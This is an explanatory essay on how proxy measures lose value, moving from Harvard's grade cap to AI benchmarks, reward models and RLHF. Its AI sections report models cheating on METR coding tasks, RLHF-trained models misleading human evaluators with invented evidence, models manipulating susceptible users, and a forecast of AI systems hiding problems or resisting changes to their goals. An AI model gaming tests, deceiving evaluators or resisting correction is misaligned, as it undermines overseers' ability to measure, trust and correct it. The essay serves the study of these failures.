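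Joshua Greene, a member of the grading committee, expects the cap to encourage students to take harder courses. According to College News, he argues that when a perfect GPA is within reach, students avoid any course that might spoil it. Once hardly anyone can have a perfect record, students risk less by taking a hard course. Some students may respond this way while others rush to small courses.

The cap stops professors from giving everyone an A, but it also makes an A depend on a student's rank in the course. Students can raise their rank by learning more or by finding weaker classmates, and the percentile ranks reward both. Students well below the top fifth of a large course may give up on an A and aim for an A-minus, which professors can still give to everyone else. If many do, grades would bunch at A-minus, and most of the class would have no more reason to study than before.

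The cap does not take effect until autumn 2027, but The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge'* (October 2026) reported that the dean of undergraduate education, Amanda Claybaugh, had urged professors to follow it before then. Some performance courses were adopting more concrete criteria, and others were considering dropping letter grades. The student newspaper's editorial board objected in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that a common grading standard doesn't require a common distribution of grades, especially in courses like Mathematics 55 that only very well-prepared students take.

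The reform may affect learning more through assessments than through the cap. In *I Voted for the Cap on A's*, Rinard (2026) describes plans for a Harvard course on happiness with a three-hour final and two in-class written exams. The Bok Center, Harvard's teaching centre, gives similar advice in *Adapting Courses and Assessments to Enable Fair Grade Differentiation*. It recommends that professors make required work difficult and base much of the grade on work they can confirm is the student's own. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's terms, these changes make an hour of gaming raise a grade less, compared with an hour of study. Professors could make them without a cap, but may have had little reason to while everyone could get an A.

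### Adjusting for difficulty

Even a grade given honestly does not show how hard the course was. In the simplest model in *Informative Grading Requires Cross-Course Comparability* (Gans and Kominers, 2026), a student's performance is ability minus course difficulty. Suppose an A requires a performance of 70 in every course. A student with ability 90 gets 65 in a course with difficulty 25 and misses the A, while a student with ability 80 gets 75 in a course with difficulty 5 and earns it. No common cut-off can prevent such reversals if course difficulty varies by more than the width of a grade. If abler students tend to choose harder courses, students with higher grades can even have lower ability on average.

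Gans and Kominers also object that, under a cap on A's, the performance needed for an A depends on who else took the course that year, so identical work can earn different grades in different years. They would rather have colleges watch each course's average grade and preserve the spread of grades within it. Yale's recent report on trust in higher education suggested something closer to this, with a college-wide average of 3.0 or another common standard.

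A full set of transcripts is enough to compare courses if some students take more than one of them. Suppose students who take both algebra and logic score 10 points lower in logic on average. A student with 76 in logic then ranks above one with 82 in algebra, because 76 in logic is worth about 86 in algebra. Two courses cannot be compared if no students link them, either directly or through other courses. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *What Does A Grade Mean?*, call the adjusted results eigengrades, after the matrix method that can calculate them.

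An exact adjustment removes whatever an easier course adds to a student's transcript, so the student gains nothing there by choosing it. Professors also lose one reason to inflate grades, because generous grading no longer attracts students who want a better record. This combination, with no transcript advantage from lenient courses and a grade that employers can still use, did best in the table of study hours. Gans and Kominers stress that other ways of gaming the system remain. A student might still choose an easy course to save time or press the professor for a better mark.

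The adjustment also needs a common standard. If few students get A's in a course, the material may be hard or the professor may be strict. When each professor sets their own cut-offs, a college can't tell which from letter grades alone. Suppose the students in one course average 60 marks and need 75 for an A, while equally able students in another average 75 and need 90. Both courses may give the same letters, although the first is harder and the second is graded more strictly. The college would need other evidence, such as a shared exam, to tell whether it should praise the first professor for stretching students or ask the second to grade less strictly.

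*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) adds that the adjustment removes the advantage of an easy course only on average, even when it leaves out a student's own results, because any one estimate of difficulty depends partly on how lucky the other students were. This matters most in small courses, where a few unusual results could make an ordinary course look very hard.

People who use grades must also want the better measure. Bailey, Rosenthal and Yoon (2014) calculated GPAs adjusted for course difficulty at a large Canadian university. The adjusted GPA predicted law school admission test scores better than the raw GPA did, but the raw GPA better predicted who got into law school. Law schools were therefore still rewarding students for taking easier courses. Marginal Revolution's *Grade Caps are Not a Good Solution to Grade Inflation* (2026) favours adjusted measures because a political science student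 could take a tough maths course without a penalty, but this is true only if the people reading the transcript look at the adjusted figure.

### Switching and repair compared

So far, the case that learning will recover is stronger if colleges repair their grading than if employers look elsewhere, mainly because the evidence on teachers shows that grading standards affect how much students learn. But colleges' repairs have a poor record. Cornell's policy helped students find easy courses, Wellesley and Princeton gave up their grade limits, and Harvard has yet to begin. Nobody has shown that students learned more under any of these policies.

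The case for employers switching measures is weaker still. Switching may have improved hiring, though even that is uncertain, and the nearest direct evidence, from business schools, suggests slightly less academic effort. It could help where students spend a lot of time chasing easy grades and the new measure also rewards what they learn. Testing interns on the content of their courses may encourage study, but recruiting through contacts gives students a reason to spend that time meeting people.

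A college's effort to repair its grades and employers' switch away from grades also interfere with each other. Princeton's strict grading hurt its students because other people still compared their raw grades with those from more generous colleges. If employers had stopped looking at grades, the strictness would have hurt those students less, but it would also have given them less reason to work. A college benefits most from repairing its grades when employers know about the repair and start using the grades again.

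Harvard's review after three years could provide better evidence than any earlier reform. If it covers only the share of A's, it will show only whether professors obeyed the cap. To find out whether students learned more, Harvard would need to compare results from before and after 2027 on some of the same exam questions, marked to the same standard and not counted toward grades.

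## Benchmarks and reward models in AI

Developers measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can usually mark. A benchmark score is a proxy for ability, much like an exam mark, and a high score attracts customers and investors. The optimistic argument should be strong here because the people who use benchmarks are technically skilled, they can inspect every task and answer, and no law requires them to keep a bad test. Developers also train their systems on proxies, which they can rebuild as often as they like.

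### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, and passes if its repair satisfies hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own repair. Some tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them. In August 2024 it released 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers used widely for the next 18 months.

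By then the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, could not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. Many tests required details that the problem report never mentioned. One task, for instance, rejected every solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation". Other tests checked for work outside the task description. In one case, the original repair had fixed three problems but the task described only one.

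The audit therefore found about 82 faulty tasks among the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score just under 84 per cent, so a score of 80.9 per cent left little room to measure further improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Language models learn from public text and code, including these projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three recent models from different companies, and each reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

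In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and showed fewer signs that models had been exposed to them in training. Others also used SWE-bench Pro, including the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and experienced engineers identified 249.

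The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. By the engineers' count, about 66 per cent of the tasks are sound, and another 9 per cent have tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass. A model that passed only these tasks would score at most about 75 per cent, so the best models must also have passed some tasks with misleading instructions or overly strict tests. They may have guessed the hidden requirements or seen the code in training, but the audit does not show which.

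### Why the scores lost information

Gaming is only part of the reason benchmarks lose their value. Exposure to the answers during training has the same effect, but it can happen without anyone intending it. A company that trains on all the public code it can find will also train on the answers unless it works to exclude them.

Nobody's behaviour after the benchmark's release caused the faulty tests. They did little harm while models were also failing most of the sound tasks. As models improved, the faulty tasks became a larger share of the tasks that still distinguished them. Real progress therefore made the benchmark less informative, as in what Meyer and Gupta call positive learning.

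Each cause needs a different remedy. Private tasks limit exposure and harder tasks leave room for improvement, but neither helps if the tests reject correct answers. SWE-bench Pro was harder than its predecessor but took its tasks from the same kind of source, where programmers had written tests to check one particular fix rather than to judge every possible one.

OpenAI did not estimate how much of the recent rise in scores came from exposure, and it competes with the companies whose models it tested. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified also covered only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole set is probably much lower than 59.4 per cent. But the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

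People who reject a benchmark once AI passes it are often accused of moving the goalposts. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth defends them, arguing that benchmarks are proxies for intelligence and that it is reasonable to update one when a system can pass it without the ability it stands for. This defence works best when critics can point to a fault in the test, as OpenAI's engineers could, because someone whose only evidence against a test is that a machine passed it could reject any test a machine passes.

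OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. It had already praised GDPval, in which experts write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, but admitted that this takes a lot of resources. Employers who replaced cover letters with interviews likewise got a more reliable measure that takes more resources per candidate.

### Entering the same model twice

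Some rankings use votes instead of tests. On the website Arena, a user sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the site combines the votes into a ranking. Models have no answer key to learn, but a company can enter several versions of nearly the same model and benefit from whichever ranks highest by chance. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this helps.

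Luck matters because the leading models are closely matched. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the top model won only 58 per cent of votes against the one in 20th place. If two such models met 30 times, the weaker would win a majority about one time in seven. Arena pools votes from many pairings, which reduces the noise but does not remove it. If ten companies have equally good models, each has a 10 per cent chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to five in 14, or 36 per cent.

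Hays and colleagues simulated new votes on Arena to see how much entering extra copies of a model would help, treating the site's published scores from January 2026 as correct. Some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy, and the gains were larger in categories with few votes. The simulation does not show that companies enter extra copies. Another research team had already entered two identical copies on the site, and one finished several places above the other.

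Users cannot solve this by judging answers more carefully, since every vote may be honest. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that the site never score a model above one that its company ranked higher. If a company ranks copy A above copy B, and A scores 1,200 while B scores 1,230, the site lowers B's score to 1,200. To benefit from a lucky score, the company would have to predict which copy would get it.

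They prove that a company gains almost nothing from copies under this rule if there are enough models and votes. A company could still misreport the order of its models, for example to stop an unlucky result for its best model from dragging down a cheaper one that leads another category. But users would keep a measure they already understand.

### A result that depends on how cheating counts

Even when testers catch a model gaming a test, they may not be able to tell what it would have scored without cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts a run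 as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Research & Development World gives the estimates that resulted from three ways of treating those runs:

| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
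|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

When a model takes a shortcut, the run does not show whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as either a failure or a success means assuming the answer. Excluding such runs removed the data for several long tasks, which are needed to tell whether a model's time horizon is nearer ten hours or 100. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures "a robust measurement".

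The choice also affects comparisons between models. As Transformer notes, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Either of the other figures would put it far ahead.

METR noticed the gaming at once and refused to trust the result, so the first steps of the optimistic argument held. But it had no better figure. Unlike users in the models of trust, METR could not later learn the truth about the runs in which the model cheated. It also depended on OpenAI for access to the model, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report because METR had received sensitive information.

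### Retraining the reward model

In training, a proxy does more than describe a system, because it determines what the system becomes. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

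1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. A lead of two points means an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, because training requires more answers than people could judge.

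If a language model is trained against a reward model for too long, the reward model's scores keep rising while people's opinion of the answers stops improving and often gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimization. The reward model was trained on the kind of answers the language model gave at the start. Further training moves the language model toward answers unlike those, particularly ones the reward model overrates.

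Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. In the simplest version, the language model writes several answers and keeps the one that a small reward model scores highest. The gain in the gold score was then roughly

d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far this selection has moved the answers from the original ones, α is how quickly they improve at first, and β is how quickly the errors reduce that improvement. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and the height of the peak. A better reward model therefore allows more improvement before the decline begins, but it does not prevent the decline.

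Developers often respond by collecting new human judgements on the latest answers, training a new reward model and starting another round. This is the purest form of the optimistic argument, because a new proxy replaces each one that fails. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this approach solves the problem, postpones it or repeats it in new forms. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large gold model in place of human judges. They ran four rounds, each with new preferences on 1,000 instructions, and repeated nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

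Retraining worked fairly well. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once training had moved the language model far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance for versions that restarted from the original language model. The gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed, though most methods gained little after the third round. Every method Wolf and colleagues tried left a small amount of over-optimisation.

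Keeping the preferences from every earlier round and training each new reward model on all of them gave the best results. Reward models trained on only the latest preferences did worse, as did combinations of old and new reward models, although combining them worked much better when the models were larger. The old examples may help because a reward model trained without them can fail to penalise a trick that an earlier one penalised. This suggests that people who replace a measure should keep a record of how others gamed the last one.

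The starting point of each round mattered even more. When Wolf and colleagues restarted from the original language model, the results improved with every round. When they continued from the latest one, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Correcting the measure therefore did not by itself undo the effects of the old one. Blending the original and latest models helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

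A developer can replace a spoiled model with a saved copy, but a school cannot undo a term that a class spent asking pointless questions. Restarting from the saved copy also discards any useful training from the last round.

The experiment used very small language models and an unusually reliable judge. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, whatever the language model learned. Wolf and colleagues therefore showed that retraining can bring a reward model closer to a judge whose standard is fixed, but human judges may become less reliable as answers become more persuasive.

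### Judges who can be misled

In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems, and the researchers knew the right answers to both. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People approved wrong answers more often than before, by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The trained models had become better at selecting or inventing evidence, and at writing faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

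People's approval of a model's answers can become a weaker sign that the answers are correct. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and people approve 90 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then correct 69 per cent of the time. If people come to approve 64 per cent of the wrong answers, that figure drops to 58 per cent. The approval rate rises, so a developer who looked only at that rate would think the model had improved.

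New judgements from the same people would not fix this, because a new reward model would learn their mistakes too. Wen and colleagues could see the problem only because they had an answer key, which nobody has for most questions people ask an AI system.

Their evaluators worked under tight time limits, and experts with more time would probably have caught more errors. But even close checking may miss problems if a model behaves differently with different users. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that a model could learn to manipulate the few who responded well to manipulation while behaving properly with the rest. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations might miss the manipulation.

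### What a proxy leaves out

In these experiments the proxy is meant to capture everything people want, but it contains errors. Other proxies leave out some of what people want. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, maximising such a proxy pushes everything it omits to its lowest possible level. Neth restates their model and questions what follows from it.

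In the model, the state of the world is a list of quantities, such as how much happiness and beauty there is. All of them use up limited resources, but the proxy counts only some of them. The proxy score can therefore be at its highest only when every uncounted quantity is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, an optimiser could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted quantity and raise the score.

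In one of Neth's examples, x is happiness, y is beauty, and true value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either costs more than the last. The best outcome is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Now suppose that someone starts with 3 of each and maximises happiness alone. These are some of the points on one possible path:

| | Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
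|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| After using spare resources | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| After cutting beauty to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| After cutting beauty to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| After cutting beauty to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, while true value rises briefly and then falls well below where it started. The last unit of beauty raises happiness by only 0.08.

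Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that, under a further condition, the harm can be arbitrarily large if the omitted quantities can fall far enough. Neth points out that they may not be able to fall that far. Someone who starts with 2 of each ends at the same point, with a true value of 4.25, slightly better off than before. The further condition also excludes cases where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can do harm in those cases too.

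Neth replaces it with a condition about the present. If the world already has some of a quantity the proxy omits, and every possible world with the minimum of that quantity would be worse than this one, then maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The condition seems plausible for things like honesty or safety, but the result is about the long run and does not show how soon the harm begins.

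The proof also assumes that an optimiser can trade any quantity for any other, but in practice many good things are hard to separate. A student who wants higher marks in a well-designed exam may have no easier way than learning the subject, and a weak AI system may find no way to raise its score except by doing what people want. A more capable system may find another way, so a proxy that is accurate enough for one generation of systems may not be for the next.

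Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that updating the proxy can solve the problem in principle. At each stage, the new proxy has to include the quantities where a unit of resources does the most and the least good, while everything else stays fixed. In the example, when happiness is 4 and beauty is 2, adding a little happiness takes four times as many resources as adding the same amount of beauty. Someone who knew this would move resources back to beauty until happiness and beauty were both 3.32, where adding to either takes the same resources. Neth objects that people who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy.

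Neth's own suggestion requires less knowledge. People maximise the best proxy they have, stop when true value starts to fall, and then look for a better proxy. In the table, they would stop at 6.58, very close to the best possible total. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when the harm comes late or has several possible causes. Wen and colleagues' evaluators would have struggled to tell, because the answers had become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

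### Whether a bad proxy could become permanent

The dispute that began with Christiano's forecast is about whether people would eventually lose the ability to make such corrections. Besides the competitive pressures and disagreements described earlier, Clarke suggests three ways this could happen. Companies that profit from a bad proxy may block regulation. People may come to depend on AI systems so heavily that they cannot switch them off, especially if nobody trains human doctors or lawyers any more. The systems may also resist correction by hiding the problem or opposing any change to their goals.

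Clarke compares the dependence to the adoption of farming, which arguably made people less healthy for thousands of years. By the time anyone could have compared the two ways of life, the population farming supported was too large for hunting and gathering to feed, and many people had lost the skills to go back.

One critic replied that this explains why people could not give up AI, but not why they could not improve it. The critic argued that society can change what social media algorithms optimise without banning social media, and cited YouTube's move from maximising clicks to learning from human feedback. On this view, only a system that seeks power could make a bad proxy permanent. Another participant agreed that such a system was the main danger, and thought the milder problem was, like failures of the education system, a missed opportunity rather than a threat to humanity's survival.

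YouTube changed its measure more than once. Recommending videos that people were likely to click on had rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 the company began to favour watch time. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who led this work, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company accepted a worse figure on its old measure, which Clarke's police chief could not risk doing. Later it asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted watch time as "valued" only if they gave four or five.

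This supports the critic, since the algorithm did not prevent the change and the company had its own reasons to make it. But most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict what they would have said. The repair therefore introduced another proxy, much like a reward model, as Christiano had expected repairs to do. It is also unclear how far viewers got what they wanted. A 2022 Mozilla Foundation study using data from more than 20,000 volunteers found that even YouTube's most effective feedback button prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations.

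The critic's argument holds only while people can still recognise what needs fixing. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training on human approval can weaken this ability, although nobody has shown that their models were seeking power. The results give some reason to expect bad proxies to last longer, but fall well short of showing that any would become permanent. Developers can look for answer keys, give evaluators more time or go back to an earlier model.

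Clarke also worries that interference with a measure may be harder to detect in AI systems than in human institutions. His example is CompStat, the New York police's system for tracking crime. According to Clarke, reported crime was down 80 per cent in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. Outsiders could learn of the discrepancy because officers were willing to talk. Rohin Shah replied that researchers can examine the inside of a machine-learning system more easily than a person's mind. But he thought that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution.

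OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a small test of using AI to help repair a measure. OpenAI reports that its agents made it practical to inspect tasks in much greater depth, which supports Shah's expectation that better AI will help people correct their mistakes. But the agents were worst at finding tests that let incomplete work pass, which make models look better than they are. The agents identified this as the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. OpenAI could see the difference only because it also had five engineers review each suspect task.
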